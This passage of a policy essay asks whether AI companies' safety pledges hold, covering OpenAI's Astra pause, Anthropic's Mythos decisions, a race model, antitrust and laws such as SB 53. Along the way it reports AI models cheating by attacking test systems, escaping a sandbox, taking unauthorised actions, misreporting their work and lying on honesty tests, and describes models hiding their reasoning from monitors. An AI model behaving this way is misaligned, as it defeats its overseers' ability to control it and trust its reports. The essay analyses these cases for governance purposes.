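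Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) reports that the main concern abroad was that Washington could use a "kill switch", although the incident had also drawn attention to the model's possible dangers. Many middle powers and emerging economies were already arguing for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI they rely on, and the block strengthened their case. Rogue AI and biological weapons had not been central to those debates.

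A leader can therefore be penalized for an act of caution if it breaks a promise that the audience cares about more. By November a later version, Fable 5.2, was on general release, but people will still remember that access can be cut off. The penalty will come slowly, because a country needs years to build a substitute and will keep buying American models until it has one.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made his pledge in a speech on 30 November 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

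He promised only to seek an agreement. If other governments refuse, he can blame them, and voters would have trouble deciding whether he tried hard enough. He would break his word only if Britain never put a proposal forward or the committee never met, and members of Parliament could check both by asking.

Parliament may also judge Burnham for declining to promise a British AI bill. One of its committees called for a bill in September, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles first. A bill would bind his government and British companies whatever the G20 did, so putting it second makes the compact a weaker signal than it could have been. There may be good reasons for this order, since a country with few leading developers gains little by regulating alone.

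### How a country could show restraint

A rival that expects the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI may attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs alone would convince such a rival to believe an American promise of restraint.

They propose to layer several weak measures. The government could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could have developers write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Several of their other ideas would make a breach easier for Congress to see or stop:

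- **Secret weapons programmes.** The Secretary of Defense can leave some programmes out of reports to Congress and tell only a few senior people on each committee. Congress could forbid this for weapons derived from AI.
- **Covert action.** A president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but can sometimes tell only eight congressional leaders, or explain the silence afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline.
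- **War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. A bill from 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so a new law would need different wording.

These measures would raise both the chance of detecting a broken pledge and the penalty for breaking it, the two areas where the nuclear statement is weakest. They could also backfire, because a country that suddenly writes rules for AI-derived superweapons may convince its rivals that it will soon have such weapons.

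Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals, like the escrow described earlier, don't depend on an audience. In an escrow, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or arrange for some of its key assets to be destroyed automatically if it struck first. A rival would have to verify that such safeguards worked and that no secret AI system existed without them. Ruling out a secret system is especially hard because it might mean tracking most of the large computing facilities in the country.

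According to this argument, the United States is very unlikely to accept constraints like these today, but it may not need to. A rival might doubt that such an overwhelming advantage is possible, that America would get it, or that America would want to abuse it. Or it might expect to catch up within a few years. In any of these cases, the rival would need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war. The argument is theoretical, and no government has tried most of these measures for AI.

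### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a newly prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, all of which are effects of AI rather than broken promises about it.

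Even those effects may not have moved many votes. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, AI did not seem to decide results outside some local races and ballot measures. The article also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while those favouring safety did well. Voters may have preferred candidates who wanted stricter rules. The safety groups may also have chosen their races better, or backed more Democrats in a year when Democrats were winning anyway.

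The elections were a poor test of whether voters enforce pledges, because hardly any pledge could yet be judged kept or broken. The president was not on the ballot, and he had signed the White House accord only five weeks earlier, with no deadlines until December. A better test would copy Levy and colleagues' design. One group would read that a president had let the army use an AI weapon without human approval. Another would read the same account and also learn that the president had promised not to do this. The difference in approval between the groups would show how much support the president lost by breaking the promise.

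Legislators may act on broken pledges before voters do. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and a committee chair can demand documents that voters will never see. The new members take their seats in January 2027, a few days after the accord's signers are due to have hired their auditors.

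## Whether pledges hold when keeping them is expensive

An AI company can lose money when customers are angry or committee chairs are hostile, but it may lose more if a rival gets ahead. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race and asks whether developers would keep their promises to be careful.

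### A race between two developers

Two developers want the same large prize, such as control of a new market. In every round, each either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast. If it wins that way, a disaster destroys everything it has gained with probability *h*.

The prize is so large that the developers' other income hardly matters. If the prize is worth 1, and a developer that gets there faster earns proportionally more per round, the expected payoffs are roughly these:

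| | Against a careful rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reckless developer | *s*(1 − *h*) | *s*(1 − *h*)/2 |

Two careful developers do better than two reckless ones when the risk *h* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but caution spreads only at a much higher risk. A developer that is equally likely to meet a careful or a reckless rival expects a payoff of 1/4 from being careful and 3*s*(1 − *h*)/4 from being reckless, so it prefers caution only when *h* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these thresholds, recklessness takes over even though both developers would be better off if both were careful.

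Han and colleagues then let the developers promise to be careful before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks freely, but one that promises and then cheats faces punishment. Under peer punishment, the honest developer slows the cheat down and loses some speed itself. Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union slows the cheat, and the honest developer loses nothing.

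The model with peer punishment has five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises to be careful? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful if the rival also promised, reckless if not; punishes cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Reckless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Reckless |
| Quietly careful | No | Careful |

Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 developers who copy successful strategies and occasionally try a different one, and calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run. Open risk-takers dominated when the risk of disaster was low. Enforcers dominated over much of the middle range, where developers need help to be careful, and there was less recklessness than when developers could punish each other but not make promises. The quietly careful dominated when the risk was high.

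Enforcers succeed because they are reckless towards any rival that won't promise, so rivals gain nothing by refusing. Their strategy resembles the conditional pledge discussed earlier, "we will stop if our rivals do".

Peer punishment also has to slow the developer that imposes it less than it slows the cheat. In one version of the model, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. If both lose the same amount of speed, the punisher's speed falls to zero and some cheats survive. Institutional punishment avoids this problem, though it worked less well in the middle range when Han and colleagues halved the penalty.

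### Where the AI industry differs from the model

No AI developer can slow a rival's research to punish it for breaking a pledge. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the rival's reputation could serve as punishment instead, but customers and investors have shown little interest in penalizing AI companies for broken pledges.

In the model, the chance of detecting cheating is also 100%, and promises cannot be revised, so the exit price from the earlier worked example does not apply. Real companies train their AI models in private and can revise their frameworks whenever they like.

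Another difference is that a disaster in the model hurts only the reckless developer, which loses its winnings. If a real AI system helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims would have had no part in the race. Society would therefore want caution at far lower risks than the model's 33%.

Han and colleagues also note that a vaccine developer needs regulators' approval before it can benefit from winning a race, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its model without such approval.

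When recklessness is dangerous enough to a company itself, the company will be careful even if it has promised nothing. This makes real cases harder to judge, because a company that holds back a model may be keeping a pledge or protecting itself.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included a promise that looked expensive to keep. If a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. A model would reach that level if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

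The framework contained no such standard, so OpenAI would have to write one. Its chief executive, or someone he chose, would make the final decision, which the board could reverse. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examined what the framework permits as well as what it claims, and called for stronger governance than self-regulation.

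The trigger arrived on the night of 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It then moved quickly:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
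| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Formally rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The pause on 7 August was partial. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra work that met the stricter controls could continue. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down, so the framework cannot be the only reason for the pause.

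OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", but gave few figures. Its monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra's release began 27 days after the company first raised the alarm. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

The framework allowed development to continue once suitable safeguards had been "specified", so whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads that word. OpenAI announced new controls on the same day as the finding, but outsiders could not compare them with a Critical standard published in advance. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became that capable. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*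 (2026).

The order of events also supports a sceptical reading. OpenAI had already restarted the large run when it gave Astra the rating that was supposed to halt development, and it began the release two days later.

However, the work did more than make OpenAI look careful, which an announcement alone could have done. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

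Several other motives could have produced the same pause. A government official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which counts against direct pressure from the White House. But the Commerce Department had forced a rival's new models off the market two months earlier, and OpenAI may have wanted to avoid the same treatment. Ignoring its own framework could also have been legally awkward, because OpenAI (2026) had explained in May how its safety practices fitted requirements in California and the European Union.

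Warnings about a model's power can also help sell it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to artificial general intelligence, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports.

Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause was partly self-interested, but it was also what the theory of costly signals predicts, because OpenAI needed to keep employees who took its promises seriously.

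### Anthropic paused without a pledge

In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It disclosed a pause about two weeks later. If that pause began soon after the incidents, which came to light in late July, it may already have been under way when Anthropic made the 14 August statement.

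The two companies make a useful comparison because one had a written promise to halt and the other had dropped its promise. Both paused for a few weeks, tightened security and resumed. Anthropic also made a fairly large shift of resources. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, or nearly 3% of the staff it had in September.

Two companies are a tiny sample, and similar incidents had frightened both. Anthropic's policy also still said the company might pause. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that OpenAI stopped mainly because of its promise.

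The written promise may have affected disclosure more. A named threshold gives staff a specific point at which staying silent would look like concealment. OpenAI's framework had one, and the company announced within a day that Astra might have crossed it. Anthropic had no such threshold for hacking, and the public learned of its pause afterward.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was harsher, saying in Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026) that these companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without putting enough in place.

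### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further in late September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, began tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

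No published threshold clearly required OpenAI to cancel the new model's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists a model's honesty as one kind of evidence a company can offer that the model is safe, but sets no pass mark for honesty. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had set that bar itself and had not disclosed where it was.

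An ordinary software company would have cancelled this model just as a cautious one would, because businesses do not want to pay for an assistant that acts without permission and then misreports its work. OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to avoid another embarrassment. That week it apologised for its models' intrusion into Australian government websites, and the White House accord was about to be signed.

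The cost was probably modest. OpenAI lost some sales and time, but it did not leave the market to its competitors. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it planned to use the cancelled model's base for further training and later GPT-6 models, as InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports. By November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises as getting better results than GPT-6 Astra at token prices 20% lower.

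The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour. The company had a more capable model ready and its developer conference was a day away, but someone there used their authority to say no.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could observe Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 more easily than its 2022 delay of Claude, because Anthropic announced the 2026 decision. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in tests that the model could discover weaknesses in all operating systems and browsers. When staff asked it in one test to try to escape from a closed environment, it did, and then emailed one of its developers to say so.

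Anthropic gave the model to about 20 organisations that run important infrastructure, such as banks and communications companies, and later to about 150. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic apparently gave up general sales of its best model even though its published safety policy does not seem to have required this. The commitments it had kept in that policy in February were mainly about dangers other than hacking.

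Anthropic gave up sales for about nine weeks, until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra protections, to its general customers and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to wait. If a criminal had used Mythos to empty a bank, Anthropic would have been in enormous trouble and might have been sued. Announcing that the model was too powerful to sell was also superb publicity. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the April decision. Anthropic was already working with officials, but the White House did not create even a voluntary review process until 2 June.

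On 12 June, after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using both models. The company could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. News reports suggested that a company using the models, and the government, had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic's nine weeks of caution had not satisfied the authorities, and every developer learned from the episode that it could lose the whole launch by releasing a model too early.

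### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most expensive refusal was Anthropic's, in a dispute that had little to do with safety frameworks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and Anthropic lost its contract in February 2026.

The contract was a small part of the cost. The Defense Department announced it in July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, less than 1% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. But the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can discourage defence contractors from using Claude.

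In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 3 September the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos, Semafor reports. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by a 2–1 vote. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

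Anthropic's conduct in the dispute is better evidence of commitment than a short pause. In Quek's terms, it resembles an installment cost that the sender could avoid. Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute at almost any time by giving way, but for months it chose not to. Government pressure might explain some other cases, but here it pushed Anthropic to give way.

Marketing does not explain the decision very well either. Claude did gain users after the refusal, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it risked its relationship with one of the world's largest buyers. It may have worried about losing staff, or about being blamed if an unreliable model killed someone. Those worries would have offset some of what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing, but not all of it.

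Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is weaker evidence about whether it would stop training a dangerous model. By refusing, the company lost one customer and some related business, but it could still compete for every other customer. A long pause would risk its whole market position. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon, so it evidently treated the two kinds of sacrifice differently.

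### Calls for a joint slowdown

If competition makes restraint expensive, the obvious remedy is for competitors to agree to hold back together. The careful firm in the earlier example would break a pledge to stop if it alone were bound, but it would keep one that also bound its competitors.

By September 2026, the companies' leaders were saying something similar in public. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. In mid-September, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk backed the call.

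A joint slowdown would create a new temptation. Once everyone else has stopped, a company that secretly continues can take the lead, so each signer needs to be able to check on the others. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes several proposals for doing this:

- Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" so that they could verify whether a company was keeping its commitments.
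- OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would make such evaluators compulsory.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-led standards body in July, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release.
- Musk suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones should test each other's models.

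Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can change a company's behaviour only if they have agreed standards, someone to report failures to, and rules that force the company to fix what they find. In Han and colleagues' model, the institution could slow down a cheat. Of these proposals, only the bill would clearly be backed by law.

Musk was also right to include Chinese developers. A pact among American companies would remove the pressure they put on one another, but each could still point to a foreign rival as a reason to leave it.

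### Why a joint pledge can break the law

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Customers normally benefit when companies race to offer better products sooner. To a subscriber, an agreement among the leading sellers to release new models more slowly looks much like an agreement among manufacturers to produce less.

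Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. A company that defends a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would have to explain why its case is different. Common testing standards are easier to defend than a shared release schedule, because the company could argue that they improve the product.

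The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement existed. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down and say so, even if it knows that its rivals are considering the same thing. Several chief executives could praise the same idea in the same week without having agreed to anything.

The law therefore creates a problem for conditional pledges. "We will slow down if our rivals do" is more informative than a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. But it also reads like an offer to competitors, and their public replies could be used as evidence that they accepted it. A vague statement of support is legally safer but gives outsiders much less information. This may be one reason the White House accord, which the companies signed 11 days after the lawsuit, did not mention slowing down.

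Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. They have a point, because an exemption could also protect talks about prices or about keeping out smaller rivals. Guidance could distinguish sharing test results, which reveals dangers, from agreeing on when to release a product.

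Companies can avoid most of the difficulty by asking for a law that binds them all. American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when those lobbying would profit from the result. A law would also reach developers that refuse to join a pact. But passing one takes time, and until then each company still has to decide alone how much business to risk.

### Did the pledges cause the restraint?

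In most of these cases, the companies also had strong reasons of their own to restrain themselves. OpenAI's August pause is the best candidate for a case in which a pledge worked, because the company had named the threshold in advance and acted within a day of suspecting that Astra had crossed it. The framework probably influenced how OpenAI announced the danger and which work it paused, but OpenAI decided for itself what counted as safe enough and when to resume.

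None of the pauses lasted long enough to test a pledge severely. The careless firm in the worked example would lose 30 by keeping its promise and 20, on average, by breaking it. If the trigger arrived but required only a month's delay, at a cost of perhaps 5, both firms would keep their promises, and outsiders would learn little about what either would do if the delay lasted a year.

A much harder test would be whether a company that had promised to stop at a clear threshold stayed stopped for many months after reaching it, while a competitor sold an equally capable model. Anthropic's original pledge might have led to such a test, but the company withdrew the pledge first. It has since paused the general release of new advanced models, though no pledge required it to. How long that pause lasts once a rival releases a better model will be more informative than anything either company did over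 the summer.

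## Whether courts and regulators can enforce a pledge

OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, and Anthropic rewrote its own promise to pause. Many supporters of safety pledges never expected companies to keep making these decisions alone. They saw a pledge mainly as a draft of a law. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards were practical, and governments would then make those compulsory for everyone. After Anthropic dropped its promise, Evan Hubinger said the plan had always depended on governments doing this.

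People who distrust the companies can take the same view. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring of company policies, Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into their returns. If they are right, a pledge is most useful before the company abandons it, while legislators can still copy it.

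### From company frameworks to law

Williams and Freund describe AI companies' frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules, which include a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

California legislators first tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves companies to write most of their own rules. Gallagher thinks legislators could pass a bill only by working with the industry's existing approach.

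According to the law firm O'Melveny, California requires a large developer's framework to address how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators, among other subjects. The company must address every required subject, but it can largely choose how strict to be.

The EU combines a pledge with law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show regulators in some other way that it complies.

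| Law | Who enforces it | What a company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's attorney general | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
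| EU AI Act, with the code as a guide | The European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most demanding promise in the frameworks, to stop if a model is too dangerous, carried over least into formal rules. SB 53 does not require companies to stop. Companies that sign the European code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which keeps part of the original promise but leaves the judgement to the company.

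The fines also differ greatly in size. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so it made the equivalent of California's maximum fine of $1 million about every 15 minutes. A European fine of 3% would have been about $1 billion. A fine that large could change a company's decision by itself, while California's maximum probably matters less than the publicity and court order that might come with it.

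### What California can punish under SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill text, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires such a company to publish a framework and comply with it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

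Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The state has to show that the company failed to publish a required document, failed to report a serious incident, broke its own framework or made a false statement. It doesn't have to identify a victim. The court then sets a penalty based on how serious the violation was.

The rule on false statements also covers statements outside the framework. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be liable if it falsely claimed in a blog post to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. It probably would not be liable if it sincerely promised such a test and later changed its mind, unless the promise was in its framework.

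A case from before SB 53 took effect suggests that promises with a measurable threshold would be easiest to enforce. In August 2025, Gallagher reports, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Had SB 53 been in effect, a prosecutor could have shown a judge both numbers. xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the judge would still have had to interpret the rule, but the measurement would not have been in dispute.

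SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

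The list of people who can receive a protected disclosure leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. The protections would not have covered the people who told a reporter that OpenAI had not provided the computing power it pledged, and they would not clearly cover a researcher dismissed for talking to METR.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A pledge can have legal force even if no AI law mentions it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its usual test for deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect what they do. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act.

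The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement by treating a company's published privacy policy as a claim about what it did with people's data. A first offence usually leads to an order, and large fines follow if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

Deception law is easiest to apply to statements about the present. "We test our models in a sealed environment" is either true or false on the day a company publishes it. "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" is harder to prosecute, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. To show that the promise was false when made, a prosecutor generally needs evidence that the company never intended to keep it.

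A fine imposed only for insincere promises would satisfy Spence's condition almost perfectly. But insincerity is hard to prove without a company's internal messages, which investigators must demand and the company may fight to withhold.

The White House accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", would be a difficult case for the FTC. The agency could act on the accord even though it lacks the force of law, just as it can act on an advertisement. The bigger obstacle is the wording that Connor Martin criticised in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. That wording states a belief, which is misleading only if the signer doesn't hold it. The accord's later statement that the companies "are committed" to the controls is a better basis for a case.

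The FTC would also have to show that the accord mattered to customers. It normally presumes that explicit claims do, especially claims about safety, but a company could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot because of an accord signed at the White House. The commissioners, whom the president appoints, would also have to decide to enforce a document that the president praised as self-policing. The Act could probably apply to the accord in some circumstances, but a case is unlikely soon.

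A case would become easier to bring after 31 December, when the companies are due to have hired their auditors. If a company announced that it had an independent auditor when it did not, it would be making a false statement about a present fact, so its report on its own compliance would be more enforceable than its original promise.

State attorneys general can act without the FTC because most states have similar laws. Florida used its law to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children, more than the risks that safety frameworks cover. But in September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.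 According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, that request was still pending in mid-November.

### What a company tells its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public also makes statements to investors, who have stronger rights to sue than customers do. This has applied to Anthropic since it filed for its November listing.

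Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement was wrong about an important fact or left out one needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price, and the company can reduce them by proving that the fall had other causes.

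Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on 24 November, so some buyers have a loss to sue over. They would still have to find a false statement, and Anthropic's long list of warnings makes that harder. Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from one of the November lawsuits. Investors who read that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry cannot easily complain if it does not pause on its own.

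For statements outside the registration documents, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can use Rule 10b-5, which forbids fraud in the sale of shares and also applies to private companies. This rule is harder to use because they must prove that the company made the misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. Investors must also show that the statement caused their loss.

In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. The SEC alleged that after the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes, Boeing publicly assured people that the plane was safe, despite knowing that a flight-control system posed a safety issue. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. An AI developer could face a similar case after an accident if it had told investors that it followed its safety framework while its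 managers knew that staff were skipping tests.

Securities law protects investors from false descriptions but doesn't require a company to be careful, so a developer can say plainly that it may abandon its pledges under competitive pressure.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project, a watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not met the required standard.

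OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI employee Steven Adler both thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before the release.

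In May, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the legal requirements in California and Europe. It covers four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For all except harmful manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model in the top tier for loss of control could hide its behaviour so well that people monitoring its reasoning could not reliably detect it escaping their control.

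The second accusation, in September, was that OpenAI had ignored this document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the watchdog found OpenAI had not assigned tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, the most prominent risk after the Hugging Face break-in.

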